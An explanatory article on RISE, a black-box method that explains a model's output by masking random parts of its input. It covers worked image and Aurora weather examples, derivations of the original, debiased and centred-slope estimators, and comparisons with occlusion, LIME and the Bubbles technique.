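# Random input masking (RISE) as black-box attribution, and the centred regression estimator

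## Explaining a model by hiding parts of its input

Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation (RISE) is a method for finding which regions of an input affect a machine-learning model's output. It hides random parts of the input, runs the model on what remains, and records the output, then repeats this with new random patterns, often thousands of times. A region matters if the output tends to be higher, or lower, in the runs that left it visible. The method doesn't require knowledge of the model's internal workings. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced it for image classifiers, and other researchers have since adapted it to global weather forecasting models.

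### A photograph and a forecast

One photograph in the 2018 paper shows several sheep, but ResNet50, a standard image classifier, predicted that it also contained a cow. Petsiuk and colleagues used RISE to find which parts of the image supported each prediction. A black sheep supported "cow", and only the white sheep supported "sheep". The researchers suggested that black sheep were scarce in the training photographs, but masking one photograph cannot confirm this.

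The weather example comes from *GeoXplain* (Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for drawing such explanations on a map or globe. Microsoft's weather model Aurora receives the state of the atmosphere at 12:00 UTC on 15 July 2024 and forecasts the humidity over Zurich at the 850 hPa pressure level, about 1,500 metres above sea level. The aim is to find which parts of the input fields, over Switzerland or far from it, pushed that forecast up or down.

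Both questions are about which regions of an input drive an output. To answer them, we need a single number to explain, called the *score* S. For the photograph, S is the probability that the classifier gives to "cow". Aurora produces fields of temperature, wind and humidity, so the analyst must first reduce them to one number, for instance by averaging the forecast humidity over a latitude-longitude box around Zurich. An *attribution map*, also called a saliency map, assigns each input location a value that measures how much it drives S.

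Each map explains one score for one input. For a photograph of two birds, ResNet50 gave "bird" a probability of 100% and "person" 39%. In the map for the "person" score, most of the evidence lies on the left-hand bird.

To hide things at random, RISE uses a *keep mask* M, a random field laid over the input with values from 0 (hidden) to 1 (kept). It starts as a coarse grid of squares, the *mask cells*. Each cell stays visible with a chance p, the *keep probability*, which Petsiuk and colleagues set at one half on a grid of 7 by 7. Enlarging the grid smoothly to the size of the input produces the values between 0 and 1. Something also has to stand where the hidden parts were, since most models cannot run on an input with holes in it. The substitute values are the *baseline*, and the model receives a blend at every location:

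masked input = M × original + (1 − M) × baseline

Where M is 0.25, the model gets a quarter of the original value and three quarters of the baseline. Petsiuk and colleagues used zeros as the baseline, so the second term vanishes and the mask dims the photograph towards black. Koprolin and colleagues used a smoothed copy of the weather field, which removes local detail but keeps the broad pattern.

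### Gradients and perturbations

Gradient methods are an older way to get an attribution map, and for many models they need much less computation. A neural network is a chain of differentiable operations, so software can compute the gradient of S with respect to the input, which gives the rate at which the score would change if each pixel changed very slightly. According to the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), gradient methods typically need one or two backward passes through the network. But the model must be differentiable, and the analyst must have access to its internals, including its weights.

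Perturbation methods change the input, run the model again and compare the outputs. They need only *black-box access*, which means being able to run the model on chosen inputs and read its outputs, without seeing its weights, activations or gradients. Customers of a cloud image-recognition service usually have only this kind of access. The same procedure works on a decision-tree ensemble or a mixture of several models without new code for each architecture, but it requires running the model many times.

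Black-box methods are useful even when gradients are available, as they are for Aurora. Koprolin and colleagues describe an analyst who begins with Integrated Gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path from the baseline to the real input. The map has positive values for temperature southeast of Zurich and negative values near Lyon. The analyst then runs RISE on the same target and finds that similar regions stand out. This agreement makes it less likely that the pattern is a by-product of the integration path. It is weaker evidence against an effect of the baseline, because Koprolin and colleagues use the same kind of smoothed field as the baseline for both methods.

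In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) counted 26 explanation methods, including RISE, that simulate removing parts of the input. They showed that three choices define each method: how to remove a part, which model behaviour to measure, and how to summarise the results for each part. Like occlusion, a simpler and older method, the original RISE replaces regions with zeros and measures the model's prediction. The two methods differ only in how they summarise the results, and this difference is the reason RISE masks at random.

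### The trouble with hiding one region at a time

Occlusion slides a patch across the image, hiding one region at a time. The value of a region is the score of the full input minus the score with only that region hidden. The method is easy to understand and takes fairly little compute. Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026), in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, count one run for the intact image and one for each patch. An image 224 pixels wide, cut into squares of 16 pixels, takes 197 runs.

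Hiding one region at a time goes wrong when two regions carry the same evidence. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications*, give a small example. A classifier has three inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs the largest of them. On the input (1, 1, 0) the output is 1. Setting either of the first two inputs to 0 leaves the output at 1, because the other is still 1. The third input is already 0, so setting it to 0 changes nothing. All three inputs therefore get a relevance of zero, even though the first two are the only reason the output is 1.

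Real classifiers also behave this way. Gu and Tresp altered a photograph of two zebras, removing one animal's head in one version and part of a body in two others. Plenty of stripes remained, and across five well-known networks the score for "zebra" always changed by less than 0.01, rising slightly on some of the altered pictures. In a photograph of a tiger, a one-at-a-time method marked the grass behind the animal as relevant. Gu and Tresp suspect that hiding a piece of the tiger likewise barely lowered the score, so the small drops from hiding background looked large by comparison.

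Gradients can miss important inputs, just as hiding one input at a time can. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a two-input network whose output stops rising once its inputs add up to 1. When both inputs are 1, switching off either one doesn't change the output, and the gradient is also zero.

Photographs often contain more evidence than a classifier needs. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports a search through 5,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, for small sets of regions that, when left visible, preserve at least 90% of the classifier's original confidence. For about 80% of the photographs, a set covering no more than a fifth of the pixels was enough, and many photographs had more than one such set.

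The most direct measurement comes from *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which studied models that answer questions about long reports, where a figure from a chart often appears again in the text. Yuan and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and hid the place officially marked as the source. When the fact had a copy elsewhere in the input, 76% to 94% of the answers stayed correct, depending on the model. Hiding every known copy left only 20% to 53% correct. For control facts that appeared in only one place, hiding that place left 11% to 33% of the answers correct. The samples are small, 25 to 32 questions with copies for each of four models, but the gap is wide in all four. Yuan and colleagues distinguish between the two tests, and the distinction applies equally to photographs. Hiding one region tests whether that region is necessary, while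 hiding every copy tests whether the answer depends on the fact. Neither test identifies the copy that the model used.

Random masking addresses this by hiding regions in combination. Suppose each input to the three-input classifier is independently kept or hidden with probability 0.5. The output is always 1 when the first input is visible. When the first input is hidden, the output averages 0.5, because it is 1 only if the second input is visible. The first input's score is the difference between these averages, 0.5. The second input also scores 0.5 by the same calculation, and the third scores 0 because the average output is 0.75 whether it is visible or hidden. Random masking compares the output with and without each input across all combinations of the other inputs, whereas occlusion does so only with all the others visible.

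Random masking only partly solves the problem of duplicated evidence. With four copies of the evidence instead of two, hiding one copy changes the output only when the other three are also hidden. This happens in one run out of eight, so the difference for each copy shrinks to 0.125. A grid of 49 cells also has about 563 trillion possible combinations of kept and hidden cells. That is too many to run, so RISE uses a random sample, which makes its estimates noisy.

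### Covariance and the slope of a line

After the runs, every location has a list of pairs, each giving how visible the location was in one run and the score the model returned. Suppose five runs on the sheep photograph gave the following pairs for one pixel on the black sheep. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic short.

| Run | Mask value M | Score S ("cow") | M minus its mean | S minus its mean | Product of the two |
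|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.20 | −0.50 | −0.20 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.10 | −0.25 | −0.30 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.200 |

The *mean* is the average, which is 0.50 for the mask and 0.40 for the score. The *variance* is the average squared deviation from the mean, and it measures how widely a quantity spreads. For the mask, the squared deviations are 0.25, 0.0625, 0, 0.0625 and 0.25, so the variance is 0.125.

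The *covariance* measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. It is the average, over all runs, of the product of the two deviations, here 0.4 divided by 5, or 0.08. When the score is above its mean in the same runs as the mask value, the products are mostly positive and so is the covariance. If the score tended to fall as the pixel came into view, the covariance would be negative. If the pixel did not affect the score, positive and negative products would roughly cancel over many runs.

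Covariance divided by variance gives the *slope* of the straight line that minimises the sum of squared vertical distances to the five points. The slope here is 0.08 / 0.125 = 0.64. The line rises from 0.08 where the pixel is hidden to 0.72 where it is fully visible, so uncovering the pixel is associated with a rise of 0.64 in the probability of "cow".

Run 2 does not fit well. The pixel was more visible than in run 1 but the score was lower, presumably because the second mask hid something else that counted towards "cow". Masking the other regions disturbs the score like this in every run, and with only five runs these disturbances could easily produce a slope even if the pixel had no effect. Over many runs they tend to average out. Koprolin and colleagues compute this slope for each cell of the global weather grid. Petsiuk and colleagues instead averaged the masks, weighted by the scores.

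### What a map describes

An attribution map describes how a model behaves when parts of its input are hidden in one particular way. Changing the baseline can change a pixel's attribution even if the model stays the same. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method depends on such assumptions, and that a map is hard to interpret unless they are stated.

A map also doesn't have to match what a person would point to. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road. If the classifier relies partly on the road, a good map has to highlight the road, but a test that rewards maps for staying inside a hand-drawn box around the car would penalize it for doing so.

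It is also easy to mistake an effect in the model for one in the atmosphere. Masking changes the model's input and measures how its output responds, so a well-estimated effect on the output is real, but it doesn't establish how the atmosphere behaves. In the Zurich case, the influential region to the south coincides with slightly warmer air, and the winds at that height blow steadily towards Zurich from western France and northern Spain. A meteorologist would find it plausible that Aurora is responding to air on its way to the city. Koprolin and colleagues nonetheless caution that such visual agreement is not enough to establish a physical mechanism. Aurora learned to forecast from patterns in past weather, and warm air to the south may merely have accompanied whatever brought the moisture.

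## The original RISE average

Petsiuk and colleagues define the importance of a location as the average score over the runs in which it is visible. Suppose for now that every mask value is exactly 0 or 1, and write Mᵢ for the mask value at location i. The importance of i is then

E[S | Mᵢ = 1]

E is the expected value, the average over all possible masks, each weighted by its probability. The vertical bar means "given that".

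For the three-input classifier that outputs the largest of its inputs, this definition gives scores of 1, 1 and 0.75. The ranking is right, but 0.75 is high for an input that never changes the output. The earlier calculation gave that input 0 because it subtracted the average output of the runs that hide it, which this definition doesn't do.

### From a conditional average to a sum of masks

With masks of zeros and ones, an analyst could go through the pixels one by one, pick out the runs that left each pixel visible, and average their scores. Petsiuk and colleagues rewrite the definition so that one sum over whole masks gives the value of every pixel at once. Write m for one particular mask, mᵢ for its value at location i, and S(m) for the score that the model returns under it. By the definition of an expected value,

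E[S | Mᵢ = 1] = Σₘ S(m) · P(M = m | Mᵢ = 1)

where the sum runs over all possible masks. A conditional probability is the probability of both events together divided by the probability of the condition, so

E[S | Mᵢ = 1] = (1 / P(Mᵢ = 1)) · Σₘ S(m) · P(M = m and Mᵢ = 1)

If m hides location i, the two events cannot both happen, and their joint probability is 0. If m shows location i, the condition holds automatically, and the joint probability is just P(M = m). Multiplying by mᵢ covers both possibilities:

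P(M = m and Mᵢ = 1) = mᵢ · P(M = m)

A quantity that is always 0 or 1 also has a mean equal to the probability that it is 1, so P(Mᵢ = 1) = E[Mᵢ]. Substituting both results gives

E[S | Mᵢ = 1] = (1 / E[Mᵢ]) · Σₘ S(m) · mᵢ · P(M = m) = E[S · Mᵢ] / E[Mᵢ]

The sum still includes every possible mask, so RISE estimates it from N masks drawn at random. If Sₖ is the score in run k and Mᵢₖ is the value of the k-th mask at location i, the *RISE average* is

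RISE average at i = (1 / (N · E[M])) · Σₖ Sₖ · Mᵢₖ

E[M] has no subscript because the expected mask value is the keep probability p everywhere. Dividing by it rescales the map without changing its pattern.

For the five invented runs on the sheep photograph, the products of score and mask value are 0, 0.025, 0.2, 0.375 and 0.8, which sum to 1.4. N · E[M] is 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, so the RISE average for that pixel is 0.56. This is not directly comparable to the slope of 0.64 for the same runs, because the slope is a change in the probability of "cow" while the RISE average is a level of that probability. The natural comparison for the RISE average is 0.40, the unweighted mean score of the five runs.

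### The procedure and its cost

In practice, RISE works as follows:

1. Choose the input and the score S to explain.
2. Draw N random keep masks.
3. Apply each mask to the input, run the model on the result, and record the score Sₖ.
4. Multiply each mask by its score, and add up the products at every location.
5. Divide the total by N · E[M].

Nearly all the computation is in step 3, which runs the model N times. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for the older image classifier VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, and they acknowledge that this is computationally heavy. No run depends on another, so the model can process the masked images in batches. The program can also keep a running total instead of storing every mask.

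One set of runs can produce a map for every output class, because the classifier returns a probability for each class on every run and the masks don't depend on the class. The maps for "bird" and "person" in the photograph of two birds can come from the same masked images, weighted by different scores. Facebook Research's *Source code for torchray.attribution.rise* computes the maps for all classes by multiplying a matrix of scores (classes by runs) by a matrix of masks (runs by pixels). A second photograph can reuse the masks but needs N new runs.

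### Masks with values between 0 and 1

The derivation assumed masks of zeros and ones, but the enlarged masks that RISE applies also take values in between. A mask with the value 0.25 at location i does not satisfy Mᵢ = 1, so a true conditional average would exclude that run. The RISE average includes it at a quarter of full weight.

Covert and colleagues show that the exact quantity RISE estimates with such masks is E[S · Mᵢ] / E[Mᵢ]. They note that this equals the mean score with the pixel included only if one ignores the enlargement step. Otherwise it is an average of the scores, with each run weighted by how visible the pixel was.

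The conditional average can differ greatly from the RISE average. Only one of the five sheep runs showed the pixel fully, so the conditional average is that run's score, 0.80, while the RISE average is 0.56. But the conditional average would not be a better target for smooth masks. RISE enlarges the grid by bilinear interpolation, so a typical pixel's value is a weighted mean of the four nearest mask cells. It reaches exactly 1 only if all four cells are visible, which happens in one mask out of 16 when p is one half. A conditional average would discard the other 15 and measure the average score when the whole neighbourhood is visible.

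### How RISE differs from occlusion and LIME

Occlusion, the sliding-window method, hides one patch and leaves everything else visible. Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, hides parts in random combinations, as RISE does. LIME first divides the photograph into *superpixels*, which are patches of adjoining, similar pixels. It then fits a linear model to the scores:

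S ≈ b₀ + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + … + b_d z_d

Here zⱼ is 1 if superpixel j is visible and 0 if it is hidden, d is the number of superpixels, and the coefficient bⱼ is the importance of superpixel j. The fit can weight some runs more heavily so that the linear model is most accurate near the original photograph. The fit also often includes a penalty that pushes small coefficients to zero.

The table compares the three methods. The numbers of runs come from Petsiuk and colleagues' experiments on photographs 224 pixels wide. Their occlusion window was 64 pixels wide and moved 8 pixels at a time, which gives 21 positions in each direction if the window stays inside the image. The last column applies each method to the three-input classifier. LIME and RISE use all eight masks, and the LIME fit weights them equally and has no penalty.

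| Method | Hidden in one run | Value given to a region | Runs | Three-input classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | One square window | Fall in the score when that window is hidden | 441 | 0, 0, 0 |
| LIME | A random set of superpixels | Coefficient in a linear model | 1,000 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| RISE | A random set of grid cells | Mean score, weighted by visibility | 4,000 or 8,000 | 1, 1, 0.75 |

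LIME gives the third input zero because its linear model has an intercept, which RISE lacks. The intercept, b₀, is 0.25 here and absorbs the part of the score that no single input accounts for.

Petsiuk and colleagues make two objections to LIME. The first is that superpixels may not match the regions the classifier uses, which is a real limitation because every pixel in a superpixel gets the same value. RISE shifts its grid by a random amount for each mask, so its maps have no fixed boundaries. The second objection is that a linear model may be a poor approximation of a complicated classifier. But RISE also reduces the classifier's behaviour to one number per location, averaged over the states of all the other locations. Neither method's map can show that two regions raise the score only when both are visible.

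Unlike occlusion, RISE does not depend on one window size. Its random masks hide clusters of cells of many shapes, so they can cover a small object in one run and most of a large one in another. But Petsiuk and colleagues report that some of their maps are noisy, especially when the objects vary in size, and they attribute this to the limited sample of masks. In their comparison, they also gave RISE at least four times as many runs as LIME and nine times as many as occlusion, so its better benchmark scores may be partly due to the extra runs.

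### Captions and object detectors

For outputs other than a class probability, the analyst has to construct the score. This is easy for image captioning, because a captioning model writes a sentence word by word and at each step gives every possible next word a probability, based on the image and the words so far. Petsiuk and colleagues use that probability as S. They keep the earlier words fixed, mask the image, and record the probability of the chosen word. For a photograph with the caption "A horse and carriage on a city street", they made one map for "horse" and another for "carriage". They also made a map for "white", since the word doesn't have to come from the model's own caption. They demonstrated this on only one photograph and did not measure how accurate the maps were.

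Object detectors are harder. A detector returns a list of *proposals*, each consisting of a rectangular box, a probability for every class and, in some detectors, an *objectness score*, which is the probability that the box contains an object of any kind. Masking the photograph can change the whole list, so no single entry can be followed from run to run. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, therefore score each masked image by how closely the detector still reproduces the detection they want to explain. Their method, D-RISE, compares that target with each new proposal:

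similarity = box overlap × class similarity × objectness

Box overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Class similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of class probabilities, which is 1 when the lists are proportional and 0 when they have no class in common. For detectors without an objectness score, such as Faster R-CNN, D-RISE leaves out that factor. D-RISE takes the highest similarity among all the proposals as S for that run, then adds up the masks weighted by these scores, as RISE does.

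Suppose the target is a cat, and the detector makes two proposals for one masked photograph. The first has a box overlap of 0.8, a class similarity of 0.9 and an objectness of 0.5, which multiply to a similarity of 0.36. The second has a box overlap of 0.95 and an objectness of 0.9, but the detector classifies the object as something else, so its class similarity is 0.1 and its overall similarity is about 0.09. The score of the run is the higher of the two, 0.36. Because the factors are multiplied, a proposal scores high only if all three are high.

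Because S is a single product, a fall in S could come from any of its factors. A bright region on the map may have helped the detector place the box, recognise the cat, or notice an object at all. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) describes a version for the default YOLOv8 detector that uses only box overlap and objectness. Maps from that version can help explain why the detector found an object in that place, but not why it chose one class over another.

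The target can also be a detection the model never made. To study a missed object, the analyst draws a box around it, sets the objectness and the probability of the correct class to 1, and runs D-RISE as usual. Gradient methods have no output to start from in this case.

In most of their experiments, Petsiuk and colleagues used 5,000 masks on a 16 by 16 grid. On an Nvidia V100 GPU, explaining all the detections in a photograph took about 70 seconds for YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN. Some of the maps highlighted areas outside the detected box, such as the ski poles for a pair of skis and the tap for a sink. Neither a map based on class probability alone nor one based on the combined score can show whether such surroundings also help the detector place the box.

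### An earlier version in vision science

Vision scientists had already used almost the same calculation to study people. Gosselin and Schyns (2001) introduced their technique in *Bubbles* to find which visual information people use to recognise things. An observer tries to identify a picture seen through randomly placed holes, the "bubbles". Comparing the right and wrong answers over many trials shows which parts of the picture help. Petsiuk and colleagues do not cite this work.

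Bonnar, Schyns and Gosselin (2001), in *Understanding Visual Categorization from the Use of Information*, applied the technique to 45 students at the University of Glasgow. The students saw ten faces, each with a neutral and a happy expression, through a grey mask with soft-edged holes. One group named the person, another told men from women, and a third judged whether the face was expressive. The researchers adjusted the number of holes so that the students answered correctly about 75% of the time. On average, the students needed 33 holes for naming, 20 for gender and 15 for expression. At the finest scale of detail, the eyes, mouth and chin mattered for naming, but only the mouth mattered for expression.

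To make these maps, Bonnar and colleagues summed the masks from all correct trials and divided the result, location by location, by the sum of the masks from all trials. If S is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the first sum is the same as in RISE. The divisor differs slightly, because RISE uses each location's expected total visibility, N · E[M], instead of its actual total. Murray and Gold (2004), in *Troubles with bubbles*, note that dividing by the actual total corrects for chance differences in how often the holes fall on each location. RISE lacks this correction, so a pixel that happens to be visible more often than expected gets a slightly higher average.

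Murray and Gold's main criticism was that showing people fragments can change how they do a task. They asked three students to judge whether a figure made of four clipped discs was fat or thin. In earlier experiments, which showed the whole figure under visual noise, all eight observers had relied on a single disc in one version of the task. When the students did that version with bubbles, each student's map had peaks at two or three discs. Murray and Gold concluded that the students used whichever disc was visible. Gosselin and Schyns defended the technique, but Murray and Gold maintained their objections in *Reply to Gosselin and Schyns* (2004). The same problem can arise with a classifier when its input contains duplicated evidence. Hiding one copy can make the output depend on another that had no effect while both were visible, and the map will then mark both.

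Murray and Gold also derived what a bubbles map estimates for a simple observer who answers according to a weighted sum of the pixel values. The map shows where the observer's weights help to give the right answer, blurred twice by the shape of the holes, plus the same constant at every location. In the Glasgow experiment, the researchers fixed accuracy at 0.75 in advance, so if no region of the face had been more useful than any other, the map would have been 0.75 everywhere. The RISE average contains the same kind of constant.

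## The constant offset and the centred estimator that removes it

For the three-input classifier, the third input never changes the output, but its RISE average is 0.75, the classifier's mean output over all the masks. The RISE average includes the mean score at every location, so a region with no effect gets the mean score instead of zero.

On a photograph, this mostly makes the map harder to read. It is a bigger problem in a weather forecast, where the score may be a temperature of about 280 K that masking changes by a fraction of a degree. The noise from the 280 K offset can then be many times larger than any real effect.

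### The mean score at every location

Multiplying out the brackets in the definition of the covariance gives a shorter form:

Cov(S, Mᵢ) = E[(S − E[S]) · (Mᵢ − E[Mᵢ])] = E[S · Mᵢ] − E[S] · E[Mᵢ]

RISE estimates E[S · Mᵢ] / E[Mᵢ]. Solving the line above for E[S · Mᵢ] and dividing by E[Mᵢ] splits this into two parts:

E[S · Mᵢ] / E[Mᵢ] = E[S] + Cov(S, Mᵢ) / E[Mᵢ]

The first part, E[S], is the *constant offset*. It does not depend on the location i, so all differences between locations on the map come from the covariance. The derivation does not require mask values to be 0 or 1, so the result also holds for smooth masks.

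The black-sheep pixel had a mean score of 0.40, a covariance of 0.08 and a mean mask value of 0.5. The formula gives 0.40 + 0.08 / 0.5 = 0.56, which is the RISE average from before. The constant offset of 0.40 makes up more than two thirds of that value.

With masks of zeros and ones, the second part has a simple meaning. Write Δᵢ for the average score when location i is visible minus the average score when it is hidden:

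Δᵢ = E[S | Mᵢ = 1] − E[S | Mᵢ = 0]

The mean score is a mixture of these two averages in the proportions p and 1 − p. Substituting that mixture into the covariance gives Cov(S, Mᵢ) = p(1 − p)Δᵢ, and since E[Mᵢ] = p,

expected RISE average at i = E[S] + (1 − p)Δᵢ

At a keep probability of one half, each location's value in the map is the offset plus half the location's effect. The first input of the three-input classifier has an effect of 0.5, so its RISE average is 0.75 + 0.25 = 1.

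The offset differs from image to image. *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* (Hatakeyama, Sakuma and colleagues, 2020) reports RISE maps for photographs of traffic signs that a classifier recognised correctly. Values ranged from 0.016 to 0.023 on one map and from 0.375 to 0.550 on another. A cutoff of 0.1 would mark every pixel of the second photograph as important and no pixel of the first. A reader also cannot tell from either range which pixels counted in favour of the sign, which counted against it and which had no effect.

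### Debiased RISE

In *debiased RISE*, Hatakeyama and colleagues redefined the importance of a location as Δᵢ itself, so that an irrelevant pixel gets zero.

As with the original method, one weighted sum over whole masks can produce the entire map. The derivation of the RISE average already gave the first of the two conditional probabilities it needs, and the second follows in the same way:

P(M = m | Mᵢ = 1) = mᵢ · P(M = m) / p

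P(M = m | Mᵢ = 0) = (1 − mᵢ) · P(M = m) / (1 − p)

The weight of each mask in Δᵢ is the difference between the two. Putting both over a common denominator gives

mᵢ / p − (1 − mᵢ) / (1 − p) = (mᵢ − p) / (p(1 − p))

With N random masks, the estimate is therefore

debiased RISE at i = (1 / N) · Σₖ Sₖ · (Mᵢₖ − p) / (p(1 − p))

The original RISE average uses the weight Mᵢₖ / p in the same place, so switching to the centred estimator takes only a small code change. When p is one half, the centred estimator gives a run weight +2 if it shows the location and −2 if it hides it.

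Hatakeyama and colleagues prove that an irrelevant pixel gets exactly zero under this definition. Pixel i is irrelevant if showing or hiding it never changes the score, whatever the rest of the mask. Each mask that shows pixel i can then be paired with an otherwise identical mask that hides it and has the same score. If the masks hide each pixel independently, the two masks also have the same probability conditional on the state of pixel i, because the rest of the mask is equally likely in both cases. Each pair therefore contributes nothing to the difference, and the total is zero.

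The proof depends on that independence, which real RISE masks lack. They start from coarse cells, so neighbouring pixels tend to be visible in the same runs. A patch of grass beside the black sheep is more visible in the runs that show the sheep, so it gets a positive value even if the classifier ignores grass. The proposition is closer to true for background several cells away. It also describes the average over all possible masks, so background values estimated from a limited sample will not be exactly zero.

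Hatakeyama and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet photographs, using 8,000 masks for each. The background value varied widely between photographs in the original maps but was close to zero in all the debiased maps. The signs also made sense. For the class "drum", the area around the drum was positive and a nearby heart-shaped weight was negative. For "suit", the suit was positive and the necktie negative. They judged these maps by eye. Their numerical comparison with RISE and LIME tested a different extension, which uses coloured masks.

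A numerical comparison based on the ranking of pixels could not have separated debiased RISE from the original. The debiased weight is equal to (Mᵢₖ / p − 1) / (1 − p), and averaging this over the runs, multiplied by the scores, gives

debiased RISE at i = (RISE average at i − S̄) / (1 − p)

where S̄ is the mean score of the N runs. Debiased RISE subtracts one number from the whole map and stretches what is left. This is an exact identity for any set of masks, smooth or binary. The debiased map therefore has the same pattern as the original, including all of its noise, and only the zero point and the scale are different.

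The open-source Python library xaitk-saliency applies the debiasing correction by default in *RISEStack*, the class that runs the whole procedure. *RISEScoring*, which only combines finished scores and masks, omits it unless the user supplies the keep probability. A user who switches between the two classes could get maps with different zero points from the same runs.

### Aurora and GeoXplain

For weather forecasts, moving the zero point is not enough, because the offset is so much larger than the effects.

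*A Foundation Model for the Earth System* (Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2024) introduced Aurora, a neural network with 1.3 billion parameters. Developers train a *foundation model* first on a broad collection of data, then adapt it to particular tasks with much less data. The team trained Aurora on more than a million hours of forecasts, climate simulations and reconstructions of past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere six hours later. They then adapted it to forecast weather, air pollution, ocean waves and tropical cyclone tracks. For longer forecasts, Aurora takes its own predictions as input and steps forward again. On a global grid with points every quarter of a degree, it beat both the leading conventional system, the European centre's IFS, and the AI model GraphCast on more than 91% of the quantities compared.

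Aurora is also deterministic (*Xaurora*, 2026). The same masked input always produces the same forecast, so all the randomness in a RISE map comes from the choice of masks. Microsoft's *Aurora 1.5* has since added 22 weather variables, hourly steps and ensemble forecasts, but the published tests of RISE on Aurora used an earlier model with six-hour steps.

Those tests come from GeoXplain, the toolkit that Koprolin and colleagues at ETH Zurich released in July 2026. It has two Python packages. One draws the maps and works with any model whose results are in the right format. The other, the Aurora adapter, runs the forecasts and computes the attributions. The score can be the forecast at a single point or the average over a box. The adapter explains it with one of four methods: plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, RISE, or ViT-CX, which hides clusters of locations that the network represents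 similarly.

Aurora takes two states of the atmosphere, six hours apart. When the adapter runs RISE, it masks one variable at a time in the later state only, and replaces the hidden values with a smoothed copy. Most of the input is left unchanged and the rest is only smoothed, so the forecast can't change much. In one of Koprolin and colleagues' test cases, the score was the temperature over a patch of the North Atlantic at the 500 hPa level, about 5.5 kilometres up. Smoothing the temperature, humidity and geopotential fields everywhere, in both input states, changed that score by only 0.52 K. The air there is at roughly 260 K, so the offset is about 500 times the change.

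An image classifier's score, by contrast, can fall from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as more of the object disappears, so the offset and the effects are of similar size.

### The centred slope

Koprolin and colleagues replaced the RISE average with what they call a centred regression estimator. It is the same slope as in the five-run sheep example:

centred slope at i = Σₖ (Sₖ − S̄)(Mᵢₖ − M̄ᵢ) / Σₖ (Mᵢₖ − M̄ᵢ)²

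Here M̄ᵢ is the sample mean of the mask value at location i over the N runs. The numerator is N times the sample covariance, and the denominator is N times the sample variance. The result has the units of the score. For a temperature forecast, it is the rise in the fitted line, in kelvin, as location i goes from hidden to fully visible.

If a location had the same mask value in every run, both sums would be zero and the slope would be undefined. The adapter therefore returns zero wherever the variance of the mask is 10⁻⁸ or less. This zero means that the runs contained no information about the location, which is different from finding no effect. The rule should almost never apply, because with a keep probability of one half and only 32 runs, the chance that a given mask cell has the same state in every run is already about one in two billion.

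**Adding a constant to every score changes nothing.** Suppose every score Sₖ becomes Sₖ + c. The mean score becomes S̄ + c, and the deviation of each run is

(Sₖ + c) − (S̄ + c) = Sₖ − S̄

as before. The mask values haven't changed either, so the slope is the same. This holds exactly for any set of masks, however few or badly balanced. A map of a temperature forecast is therefore identical in kelvin and in degrees Celsius.

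The other two estimators don't have this property. Adding c to every score adds c · M̄ᵢ / p to the RISE average at location i and c · (M̄ᵢ − p) / (p(1 − p)) to debiased RISE. The expected value of M̄ᵢ is p, so the expected additions are c and zero, respectively. In any actual sample, though, M̄ᵢ differs a little from p by an amount that varies between locations, so the offset is constant across locations only in expectation.

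**Centring one factor of the numerator is enough.** Multiplying out the first bracket gives

Σₖ (Sₖ − S̄)(Mᵢₖ − M̄ᵢ) = Σₖ Sₖ(Mᵢₖ − M̄ᵢ) − S̄ · Σₖ (Mᵢₖ − M̄ᵢ)

Deviations from a mean sum to zero, so the last term vanishes and it is enough to centre only the masks. By the same argument, centring only the scores is also enough.

The mean subtracted from the masks has to be the sample mean M̄ᵢ. Debiased RISE subtracts the expected value p instead, and the deviations from p don't add up to zero. Anyone whose software offers only debiased RISE can fix this by subtracting the mean score from all the scores before combining them with the masks. The numerator is then exactly that of the centred slope.

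Centring the scores first also reduces rounding error. With 1,024 masks and scores near 280 K, the running total of score times mask value reaches about 143,000, where adjacent 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.016 apart. A slope of 0.001 K with binary masks corresponds to a numerator of only 0.256, so the accumulated rounding error from a thousand additions could exceed it.

**For binary masks, the slope is the difference between two group means.** Let n₁ be the number of runs that show location i and n₀ the number that hide it, with mean scores S̄₁ and S̄₀. The mean mask value is n₁ / N. With only the masks centred, the numerator is

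n₁ · S̄₁ · (n₀ / N) − n₀ · S̄₀ · (n₁ / N) = (n₁n₀ / N) · (S̄₁ − S̄₀)

and the denominator is

n₁ · (n₀ / N)² + n₀ · (n₁ / N)² = n₁n₀ / N

The common factor cancels and leaves S̄₁ − S̄₀. This is the natural sample estimate of Δᵢ, which debiased RISE also estimates. Debiased RISE divides each group's total score by the group's expected number of runs, Np or N(1 − p), whereas the centred slope divides by the actual number. If a location is visible in a few extra runs by chance, debiased RISE counts the extra scores toward the location's importance.

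The regression view also explains where the offset came from. For binary masks, the mean score of the visible runs, S̄₁, is the slope of a least-squares line forced through zero. The line therefore predicts a score of zero when the location is hidden, so a forecast of 280 K looks like an effect of 280 K. Fitting an intercept as well keeps that constant out of the slope.

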